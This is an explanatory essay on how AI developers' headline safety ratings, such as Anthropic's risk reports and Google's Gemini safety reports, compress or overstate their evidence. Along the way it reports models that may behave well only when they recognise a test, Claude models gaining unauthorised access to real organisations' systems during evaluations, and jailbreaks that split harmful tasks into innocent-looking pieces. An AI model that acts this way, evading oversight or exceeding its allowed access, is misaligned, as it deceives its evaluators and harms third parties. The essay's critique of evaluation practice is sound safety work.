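# When headline safety conclusions in AI model reports outrun their evidence

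## What is a headline safety conclusion, and what should it rest on?

A headline safety conclusion is the short judgment about danger that an AI developer places in the summary, abstract or rating table of a report on its models. Typical examples are "very low risk" and "does not reach the threshold". Developers of the most capable AI systems publish these reports to explain what they tested, what protections they apply and why they think it is acceptable to release a model or keep using it. The reports are long and technical, and most readers remember only the headline.

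In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised its rating of the danger from misaligned models (models that act on aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with the change. So did most of the coverage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The one-word rating summarizes a chapter of more than sixty pages in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026).

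### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, safeguards and known limits. The developer's own staff write it, and customers, outside researchers and officials read it to learn what the model can do. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, has at least eight chapters. A headline conclusion usually appears near the front. For example, in the opening summary of the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two forms of one later model, Anthropic wrote of alignment that "our overall assessment remains that risk is low".

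A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer rates the overall risk from its models, taking its safeguards into account. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, calls for one every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a set date, plus some that the company uses only internally. Specialists at Anthropic draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The company then shares it with its board and staff and publishes a redacted version. Anthropic also issues risk documents on single models, such as the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview.

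A safety case is a structured argument, from evidence up to a top claim, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. "Acceptably" commits the writer to a standard that the system must meet. Anthropic avoided that commitment in a trial risk report published in October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Bowman, Wagner and colleagues explained that they chose the title because they were setting out the level of risk as they saw it, not arguing that the company had achieved "a specific pre-determined level of risk", as the term "safety case" might imply.

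Company policy at the time required an affirmative case for safety only for models above a certain level of ability, and Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4, the pilot's main subject, did not cross it. Anthropic (2025) therefore described the pilot as "not currently load-bearing" under the policy, meaning that the policy did not depend on it. A month later, Bowman (2025) blurred this distinction by calling the same 60-page document, the product of six months' analysis, a safety case in the title of *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. The pilot's own, more modest title does not claim that the risk is acceptable, but the pilot still needs to show that the risk is as low as its summary states.

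### The rating table of February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under the current version of the policy, runs to more than 100 pages. Its executive summary has a table with a column for each of four threats. The bottom row gives the ratings, each of which condenses a whole chapter.

The table relies on the term "capability threshold", which means a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. The developer sets this level in advance. For example, Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons is the ability to give significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.

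| Threat | Rating | Chapter behind the rating | Main support for the rating | Threshold reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model inside an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible | Chapter 2 (45 pages) | Findings about the model's aims, limits to its ability, monitoring | Yes, by some models |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Chapter 3 (5 pages) | Limits to the model's ability | No |
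| Known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Chapter 4 (17 pages) | Safeguards for the stronger models, limited ability for the weaker ones | Possibly |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty | Chapter 5 (7 pages) | Limits to the model's ability | No |

The last two columns show why "below the threshold" and "low risk" are separate claims. Whether a model crosses a threshold depends on what it can do, while its risk rating describes the harm that remains once safeguards are in place. Anthropic judged that some of its models had crossed the threshold for sabotage but still rated that risk very low. It found no sign of consistent dangerous aims in these models and thought its safeguards would probably detect a model that capable if it made many suspicious moves.

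When a rating rests on what a model can't do, it depends heavily on elicitation, which means testers' efforts to draw out the model's full ability, for example with tools or repeated attempts. A model that fails a test under weak elicitation might pass under stronger elicitation. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its earlier evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step, though it thought the evaluations were unlikely to have substantially underestimated the model's ability.

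Load-bearing evidence is the evidence a conclusion needs in order to follow. The sabotage chapter of the February report is unusually open about this evidence, listing thirteen load-bearing claims and an example of what would undermine each. One claim is that many forms of monitoring let Anthropic see how the model behaves. It would fail if Anthropic deployed a new model in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff could see what the model was doing. Readers can check such a list against later events, which they couldn't do if Anthropic had written only "very low but not negligible".

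### Five things inside one short phrase

A phrase like "very low risk" can run together likelihood, severity, analytic confidence, scope and a decision.

The word "risk" usually mixes likelihood, which is how probable the stated event is, with severity, which is how much harm it would do. A common way to combine them is expected harm, the probability of each harm multiplied by its size and added up over all the harms. A 1-in-10 chance of 10,000 deaths and a 1-in-10,000 chance of 10 million deaths both come to 1,000 expected deaths. Few people would treat the two situations alike, but readers can't tell them apart when the risk is described in a single word.

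The February table attaches no numbers to its ratings, so a reader cannot tell whether "low" describes the chance of the event or the chance weighted by the damage. Automated research has the lowest of the four ratings, although Anthropic wrote that the value at stake could be several times that of any other threat in the report, and that its staff had no consensus on a specific likelihood. On novel weapons, Anthropic considered each step towards an attack plausible but the whole sequence "highly unlikely", with possible damage far beyond that of COVID-19. All four ratings cover only catastrophic harm, which Anthropic illustrates with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, so a model rated "very low" could still cause a good deal of less severe damage.

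Analytic confidence is how well founded a judgment is, given the quality of its sources and reasoning. It varies independently of likelihood. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can be highly confident that the chance of heads is about even, while someone who has only glanced at a bridge can think it unlikely to collapse but have little confidence in that judgment. In the February table, only the novel-weapons rating mentions uncertainty. But in the chapter on known weapons, Anthropic reported "significant uncertainty about the level of risk actually posed" by Claude Opus 4 and its more advanced models. It did not know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagreed about how much hands-on laboratory experience matters, and the tests used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. This does not contradict the known-weapons rating, because the passage concerns the models' abilities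 and the rating also accounts for safeguards. But the rating does not mention the doubt about ability, and someone who reads only the table cannot tell how much of that doubt the safeguards remove.

A conclusion's scope is the models, safeguards and date it applies to. For the October 2025 pilot, Anthropic took most of its evidence from before 20 August and finalised the text on 26 October. The pilot's conclusion covered Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, for which Anthropic had already published system cards. Anyone who took "very low" in late October to describe Anthropic's current models was therefore reading it too widely. In the February report, the rating for known weapons assumes that the stronger models run behind classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. The rating would not apply to a copy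 of the model without them.

The decision is what the developer does about the risk. Under the February table, Anthropic concluded that its continued development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do useful things. This judgment weighs benefits as well as dangers, so a reader could accept all four ratings and still reject the decision because a private company should not impose even a low risk of catastrophe on everyone else, or could find the ratings too optimistic and still think the benefits justify the risk.

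The report's sixth chapter repeats this judgment but adds that Anthropic may be speeding up other developers who have weaker safeguards, which Anthropic called a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" to the finding of low risk. The executive summary omits this caveat.

### False, unsupported and vague conclusions

A headline conclusion should be one that a careful reader would reach, as worded, from the report's evidence alone. Private briefings and reassuring events after publication don't count towards it. The wording must also match the strength of the evidence, so evidence that supports only "probably low" does not justify "very low". Anthropic uses a related standard in its policy on redactions, which counts a public report as significantly redacted if its readers "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions".

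The rating for novel weapons does fairly well on this test. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on a set of creative biology questions, against 0.14 for people with doctorates, and it passed the upper threshold on three of six tasks in computational biology. But in a trial in which PhD-level experts had to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus, the protocols contained 5.6 critical failures on average, and Anthropic had required only 1.8 to rule out the dangerous level of ability. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not yet worked out which kinds of help from an AI would matter most to an attacker. This mixed evidence could support a conclusion of "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It would be much harder to justify plain "low", the word Anthropic used for all four threats in the paragraph under the table.

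A conclusion can go wrong in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

A conclusion is false if it does not match the facts. "Anthropic's bioweapon filters covered all its contractors' chats in February 2026" would be false, because the filters were off for 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026, as The Next Web reported. That gap undermines a claim about safeguards, but it does not settle whether the rating of "very low but not negligible" for known weapons was false. The rating concerns the chance of a catastrophe, and contractors may have posed little danger with or without filters.

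A conclusion is unsupported when it goes further than the evidence in the report, even if it is true. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic's "very low" rating for automated research but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. An unsupported conclusion needs better evidence or weaker wording, and showing that nothing bad has happened since does not repair the original argument.

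A vague conclusion cannot be checked. In a risk document on a single model, Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models, without saying how much higher. A longer paraphrase does not always help. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the pilot report's "very low but not negligible" meant that the models posed no "significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe. One reader could take that to mean a chance of 1 in 50 and another 1 in 100,000, and no test result could show which of them had understood it correctly.

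## How does an uncertain test result become a confident conclusion?

Most conclusions in an AI model report start as a score on a set of tasks. The developer compares the score with a threshold, infers what the model can do, rates the risk given that capability and the safeguards in place, and then shortens the rating for the summary. Each step adds an assumption and can drop a caveat. The essay *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* describes the start of this process as compression, in which developers reduce their internal evidence to scorecards and threshold statements that they tie to their own policies.

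### From a task score to a summary sentence

*Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025) gives enough detail for a reader to retrace the steps from test result to conclusion. The report dates from June 2025, and Google has since replaced the models, so the results don't describe its current ones.

Google calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels", and two of them concern AI research. A model reaches the autonomy level if it can fully automate AI research and development at a competitive cost. It reaches the uplift level if its use substantially accelerates AI progress, for instance to twice the rate of 2020–2024.

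Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on RE-Bench, a public set of seven machine-learning problems that each take a skilled person several hours. In one of them the model must speed up a training script while leaving the resulting model the same. Google left out two problems that need internet access. It allowed a total of 32 hours, split into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, and on most problems it counted the best run. A score of 0 stands for a poor but valid solution that the model receives at the start, and a score of 1 for an expert's reference solution:

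score = (model's result − starting result) / (expert's result − starting result)

If the starting result is 10, the expert's is 50 and the model's is 60, the model has gained 50 and the expert 40, so the score is 50/40, or 1.25. Gemini's best runs scored between 0.5 and 1.25 and beat the expert's solution on two problems, but its average performance was below the human baseline.

To treat these scores as evidence about automated research, Google had to assume that the problems are a good proxy for that work. It acknowledged that the problems are short, need little context and represent a small part of AI research. A high score may therefore overstate how well a model would do on a long project, and a model with a low score may have abilities that the problems don't test.

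Google also had to assume that its elicitation was adequate. It ran Gemini in agent software from METR "with minimal adjustment", so the scores may understate the model's ability.

Google then compares the score with an alert threshold, an early-warning score that it sets well below the critical level. For RE-Bench it put the alert threshold above human performance, because it expected AI systems to match people especially early on short, self-contained problems. That is a fair reason, but because the threshold is that high and is an average over all the problems, a model can outdo experts on some of them without setting off the alert. The text does not state the threshold's value, so readers cannot tell how close Gemini came.

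An easy test is better at ruling out a danger than at establishing one. Google made this point about its multiple-choice biology questions, which cover knowledge that an attacker would need but that isn't enough for an attack. A model that fails such a test is probably not dangerous in that respect, but it is unknown whether one that passes is. Anthropic followed this logic in September 2026, when a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range of a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic thought the test had become too easy and noted that the targets were simulated people, so it classified the result as inconclusive and used the same word in its summary.

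Google's statement about Gemini's ability was less careful. Google had no dedicated test for the uplift level. It reasoned that a model below the alert threshold for full automation probably couldn't speed up any significant part of research either, and concluded "Likely no". This inference is weak, because a tool can double a researcher's output without being able to do the whole job. Google made the same distinction in its cybersecurity section, where it wrote that poor results on its older hacking challenges rule out full automation but not uplift, because attackers could still work faster on stages the challenges don't cover.

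The judgment then lost its qualifications as it moved towards the front of the report.

| Place in the report | Wording that covers the uplift level | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Section on machine-learning research | "Likely no" | Nothing: the section states that there was no dedicated test |
| Table of results | "CCL not reached" | The word "likely" and the missing test |
| Caption to the table | "unlikely to pose significant risk of severe harm" | The difference between a level of ability and an amount of risk |
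| Introduction | "did not reach any of the Critical Capability Levels in any area" | The early warning in cybersecurity |

The largest leap in reasoning is in the caption. Google defines a critical capability level as one at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without suitable safeguards. A model just below that level does not necessarily pose little risk, because harm could rise gradually with ability and Google chose where to set the level. The caption's argument holds only if serious danger begins at that level.

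The early warning missing from the introduction was that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. Google thought a version released in the following months might reach the critical level, and it was speeding up its protections. The cyberattack row in the results table has the same cross as all the others.

A conclusion about a product also depends on the tested version being the released one. Google ran its deception tests on a March 2025 preview. Its outside testers used a May preview and never tested the final candidate for general release. Developers can avoid this gap. Anthropic ran the final rounds of its safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a nonprofit's comparison of developers' tests.

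Google disclosed the awkward result, and repeated in the summary at the end of its frontier-safety section that Gemini's best performances on two problems exceeded the expert solutions. Someone who read that far could learn nearly all the details, but someone who stopped at the introduction would not have known that it left anything out.

Google's wording has since become more specific. As quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' documents, the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports together that the model reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity and that it did not reach the critical level. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report, also gives two findings on AI research. The first is that "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and the second is that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved.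 The words "significant" and "end-to-end" leave room for large gains in single stages, but the second finding covers those stages. The first finding is also a claim about acceleration itself, which Google had inferred in 2025 from a test of something else.

### What Anthropic meant by "not found evidence"

Once a model crosses a threshold, its risk rating also depends on the assumption that its safeguards work. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons and released it behind extra safeguards, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), published on 22 September. On cyberattacks, the company wrote in the summary that it had chosen a temporarily wider safety margin, and added, "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards.

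The sentence describes a search that found nothing. How much a reader can learn from that depends on what Anthropic was looking for and how likely the search was to find it.

"Critical" is the top band of a five-band scale that Anthropic published as an early draft. Each band is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores for how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A technique that takes months of specialist work to discover scores zero on the last criterion. Anthropic's sentence would still be true if the company knew of a "high" jailbreak, one band lower.

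Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, contains almost the same sentence about Fable 5.1, whose safeguards the company later called comparably robust to those of Opus 5.5. According to the card, Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. It found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many tasks. A second company, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. A third, Gray Swan, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use.

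This is decent support for the sentence as worded. A critical jailbreak is by definition easy to obtain, so 74 hours of skilled work would have had a good chance of finding one. The search offers much less assurance about techniques that a well-funded group could find in six months. Anthropic wrote in the body of the card that it did not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust, but left this out of the summary.

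The summary also omits some near misses. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks. In ten, the testers had split a task into innocent-looking pieces, and four of those ten produced a working attack after a weaker model helped to assemble it. Anthropic judged that its policy allowed the pieces Fable 5.1 had supplied and that the weaker model had contributed the critical steps. It also expected weaker models to produce comparable results on their own. Even if these judgments are correct, the conclusion of "no evidence" depended on a decision about what to count.

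The related phrase "no statistically significant effect" can obscure even more. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), Chan examined an OpenAI experiment on whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological weapon. OpenAI divided the work into five stages, from having the idea to releasing the agent. With access to GPT-4, students did better on three stages and experts did better on all five. OpenAI treated the stages as five separate tests and corrected for multiple testing, which lowered the significance threshold for each stage from the usual 5% to 1%. No stage met that threshold, and OpenAI reported no significant effect. Chan objected that the stages belong to one task and that their combined scores show a significant improvement for people with some expertise. The objection is a good one, because such corrections guard against chance findings among unrelated hypotheses, and the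 question here was whether the model helped with the whole task.

Sometimes the evidence exists but nobody has looked at it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that a July 2026 review of old test transcripts found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

### How much an empty search rules out

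Suppose a model does something dangerous at a fixed rate *p* each time a tester gives it the chance. The probability that *n* independent trials pass without a single failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that a clean run still allows at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

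*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. After 100 such trials, the true rate could still be about 3%. A bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a model that failed at that rate would still fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the bound, a run with no failures would occur less than one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability would require an assumption about how likely different rates were before the test.

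Google's deception tests show how loose such bounds can be. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no successes in 50 trials each on eight of 11 challenges that tested whether it could understand and change its own situation. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 6% on its success rate for each of the eight. A model with a success rate close to 6% would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 50 attempts. None of Gray Swan's 100 harmful questions got a useful answer, which gives a bound of 3% if the questions are a fair sample of what attackers would ask.

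The rule suits failures that recur at some rate. A hidden aim or a critical jailbreak is either there or not, and for such problems Bayes' rule is more useful. It needs a prior, which is the probability of the problem before the search, and a detection rate *d*, which is the chance that the search would find the problem if it existed. If the search never raises a false alarm, then

P(problem, given an empty search) = prior × (1 − *d*) / [prior × (1 − *d*) + (1 − prior)]

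If 100 of 1,000 models have the problem, the prior is 10%. A search that catches half the cases finds 50 and clears the other 950 models, of which 50, or about 5.3%, have the problem. A search that catches nine cases in ten clears 910 models, of which ten, or about 1.1%, have it. To get the figure down to 0.1%, the search would have to catch about 99 cases in 100.

A developer could write "we found no evidence" after any of these searches. Readers cannot tell from the number of prompts or hours what share of problems the testers would find, either. One way to estimate that share is to plant known problems in a model and count how many the testers find.

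Both calculations are less reassuring when the trials resemble one another. If the 6,700 prompts from 10a Labs were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 0.045%. But if they were 67 approaches, each in 100 wordings that succeed or fail together, the effective number of trials would be 67 and the bound would rise to about 4.5%. Similarly, a second, independent search that catches half the cases would cut the remaining probability from 5.3% to 2.7%, but a second search with the same blind spots as the first would leave it at 5.3%.

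A model that recognises tests causes a worse problem, because it may behave well only while it thinks someone is watching. Ten thousand clean trials then show how the model behaves under test but are weak evidence of how it behaves in use. This lowers the detection rate in the Bayesian calculation. Suppose a model with the problem being tested for has an 80% chance of recognising the whole search as a test and behaving well throughout. A search that would otherwise detect the problem 90% of the time now detects it 18% of the time, and a clean result lowers a prior of 10% only to about 8.4%. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed among the limits of its analysis that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

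### Innocent and interested causes

Caveats can disappear without anyone wanting to mislead, simply because summaries leave things out. METR (2026) called its evaluation of Opus 5.5 preliminary and wrote that it was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. It did not assess the model's alignment. In the summary of the system card, Anthropic wrote that external testing of the model's research abilities "produced findings consistent with this determination". The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR as one of the external evaluators that tested the model before release. All three descriptions are accurate, but a customer who read only the announcement could easily think that METR had approved the model as safe. The system card includes METR's own text with its limits, which suggests that the caveats were dropped for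 brevity more than concealment.

Binary thresholds have a similar effect. They require a yes or no on whether a model has reached a level, and Google's table had no place for "likely". In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google assessed the model against a second set of capability levels, besides the critical ones, for loss of control and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, which allows more than a single yes or no in those areas.

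The evidence on deadlines is more circumstantial. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, and critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Anthropic gave METR access to Opus 5.5 over 10 business days for testing. Both cases show a tight schedule around a release, but neither shows that haste changed the wording of a conclusion.

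Competition gives developers a reason to present results favourably, and there is direct evidence that OpenAI did so with ordinary benchmarks. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o, it reported a score of 88.7% on a general knowledge test, obtained by prompting the model to reason step by step, alongside rival models' scores obtained without that technique. Chan pointed out that GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the same conditions as its rivals. OpenAI disclosed its method in a caption, and Chan cautioned that exaggerated claims are not necessarily deliberate, because it is hard to know how well a model performs. A high score on a general knowledge test helps to sell a model, whereas on a test for dangerous abilities a low score is more convenient for the developer, and weak elicitation would be enough to produce one.

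A developer that helps assess its own models has an opportunity to soften the conclusions. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. Outside groups wrote their own reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google's experts then rated the severity of their findings and decided whether they crossed a critical level. METR drafted the summary of its work on Opus 5.5, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed it off. These arrangements are easy to document, but it is harder to establish from published text whether a developer used them to soften a conclusion, and some evidence suggests otherwise. Google keeps its release evaluations separate from the team that develops the models. Anthropic raised its own rating of misalignment risk in August 2026, which it would have had little reason to do if it always softened its conclusions.

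## What did reviewers find behind one "very low" rating?

Outsiders can seldom check how a developer arrived at a rating, because most of the material behind it is private. Anthropic's February 2026 rating for automated research is an exception. It rested mainly on a staff survey, and Anthropic showed METR the questions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, examines five pages in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

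Anthropic was concerned that AI able to do most research by itself could speed up technology enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or could pursue dangerous aims of its own while doing the work. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research because it could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and concluded that the overall risk was very low.

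### Why the rating rested on 16 people

Anthropic would once have supported the first step with test scores, but by February most of its tests were saturated, meaning the model scored too close to the top for them to distinguish it from a more dangerous one. One internal set of machine-learning problems was saturated on most tasks. A second set used scaled-down versions of research projects that Anthropic's staff had worked on. Its designer had judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out the model being equivalent to an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. Anthropic could therefore no longer use the test to rule out that the model could do a researcher's job, although the score doesn't show that it could.

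The other measurements in Anthropic's table of evidence were of limited help. Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard problems on SWE-bench Verified, a public software test. A better model could score much higher, but the test covers only the programming part of research. Anthropic also tracked how fast its models were improving and estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady over the past year.

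The remaining evidence was a survey of 16 technical staff. It fills one of the table's five rows, with no indication that it matters more than the others. METR identified it as the primary evidence for ruling out the dangerous level of ability, and Anthropic had told the respondents that the survey was "one of our main inputs" to that decision.

The staff's comments are useful evidence. Staff reported that Opus 4.6 could not manage an ambiguous week-long task by itself, lacked the context to set priorities within the company and had trouble revising a plan when new information came in. Those would be serious weaknesses in a researcher. But the comments describe the model as staff had used it, in some cases before training had finished, while the decisive question was what it might do after three months of improvements to the software around it.

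### What "none of the participants" meant

That question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model carry out long tasks). The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Eleven people chose it. Anthropic sent the other five direct messages to clarify what they had meant. Four of them then put the chance below 50%. The fifth never directly answered the question, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that the five had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It added that it expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous in the future".

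In the risk report, Anthropic wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The report omitted the five initial answers, which the system card had disclosed, and the word "modest". Dropping "modest" made the result sound slightly stronger, because staff who doubt that modest improvements would be enough might think differently about large ones. METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and one did not directly answer.

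Even that summary would have given little information about risk. All fifteen would have ticked "unlikely" whether they thought the chance was 1% or 45%. Anthropic could have written the same sentence about them in either case, since someone who puts the chance of an event at 45% does not believe that it will happen. The answers fit any probability from zero up to 50%, which METR called "an extremely wide range" and classed as a significant problem. It suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage.

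A larger survey with the same options would not have narrowed the range, because 1,600 answers of "under 50%" are as compatible with 45% as 15 are. Sample size affects how well the respondents represent their colleagues. Even if the fifteen had been a random sample of the technical staff and had all given the same answer without prompting, up to 18% of the staff could still have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18). In fact, nearly a third of the respondents disagreed at first. METR treated the small sample as a minor issue, which seems right because a larger one would have helped little.

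Anthropic had a fair reason to contact people who seemed to have misread the question, but it contacted only those whose answers implied more risk. Someone who had misread the question in the other direction, and ticked "unlikely" by mistake, would not have heard from it. METR also thought that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think this had happened much, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges, and it rated the problem as minor.

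The survey's wording could have pushed answers the same way. The title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that requires stronger protections, and staff read in the first line that their answers would help rule that level out or in. The crucial question appeared in a table of abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it reasonable to tell people what a survey is for, but recommended more neutral wording.

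METR's more serious doubt was whether staff could give calibrated estimates at all, meaning that things they gave a 10% chance would happen about 10% of the time. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's judgments about AI's effect on their own work. It was especially doubtful that people could judge the upper limits of a model they had not used for long. A finer scale would show the developer more precisely what staff believed, but those beliefs could still be badly wrong.

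### From an entry-level job to a catastrophe

There is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's conclusion that doesn't depend on the survey being precise. Replacing an entry-level researcher is a long way short of automating research, and automating research does not by itself cause a catastrophe. If a catastrophe could come only by that route, its probability would be

P(catastrophe) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*)

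where *A* is that the model can replace an entry-level researcher, *B* that it can automate research as a whole, and *C* that a catastrophe follows. The survey puts the first term somewhere below 50%, assuming the staff were right. Suppose it is 40%. If the second term is 10% and the third 1%, the product is 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. If they are 50% and 20%, it is 4%. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that the rating depends heavily on two quantities that Anthropic did not estimate. On the third, Anthropic wrote only that very severe effects were "at least plausible" once AI could automate nearly everything people do to advance research.

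METR objected that *B* is not necessary. AI could write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people still chose the direction of the research. This would not be full automation, but it could still speed up AI progress enormously, with many of the same dangers. In the February chapter, Anthropic argues only that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. The capability threshold in Anthropic's recommendations for the industry is broader, covering models that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Anthropic still concluded in the chapter that its models did not meet that threshold.

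This gap is much the same as in Google's "Likely no" for Gemini 2.5, but here the survey results were a reason to address it. Respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Such estimates are unreliable, for the reasons METR gave, and a researcher who works twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers. Anthropic could still have used the estimates to discuss acceleration, but instead it noted that they were more modest than those in earlier surveys of its heaviest users.

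The chapter also applies its conclusion about AI research to all research without justifying the step. The rating covers fields from robotics to cyberwarfare, and Anthropic chose AI research as its early indicator because it understands that field best. METR thought the choice was probably correct but wanted Anthropic to argue for it, for instance by comparing AI with human experts in several fields or by running trials of how much AI helps specialists. METR said it lacked the expertise in areas such as biological weapons to investigate the point deeply itself.

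Anthropic did look at other fields in its August 2026 report. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that one robotics specialist the company interviewed estimated AI had sped up robotics work by about 10%, and that physical bottlenecks limited the effect in biotechnology. One interview is weak evidence for a whole field, but it fits Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be affected first.

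Finally, Anthropic rated the same risk differently in two places in the chapter. Early on, it wrote that the model's limits were enough to consider the risk "low for the time being". Two pages later, citing the same limits, it wrote "very low", and it used that rating in the summary table. It offered no further evidence for the stronger wording.

### Agreement on other grounds

METR judged the reasoning behind each claim separately from the claim itself. Its main ratings, from the updated version of the review, were these:

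| Claim in the February chapter | Quality of the reasoning | Does METR agree with the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe is very low | Significant issues | Yes |
| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

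METR was unsure that Anthropic's argument could establish even a "low" rating, but it agreed with "very low" because it had other evidence. It had run its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. METR wrote that it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion if it relied only on the original report.

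Those months of public use are good evidence against full automation, which would be hard to overlook when so many people had access to the model. They are weaker evidence against a large speed-up inside one company, which outsiders might not notice. That use also came after the report, so someone reading it in February could not have relied on it to reach METR's conclusion.

METR received private evidence about the model: an analysis of how Anthropic's staff used it, its scores on an index of general ability, and examples of its mistakes. This evidence pointed towards lower risk, but METR still considered outside evidence necessary before it could call the risk very low.

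The lack of "critical" issues in the review is less favorable to Anthropic than it sounds, because METR reserved that label for problems serious enough to make it significantly disagree with the key conclusion. METR already had other reasons to accept the conclusion, so it could find an argument weak without calling the problem critical. It acknowledged that without the outside evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and, if the answers were inadequate, would probably have called some of the issues critical.

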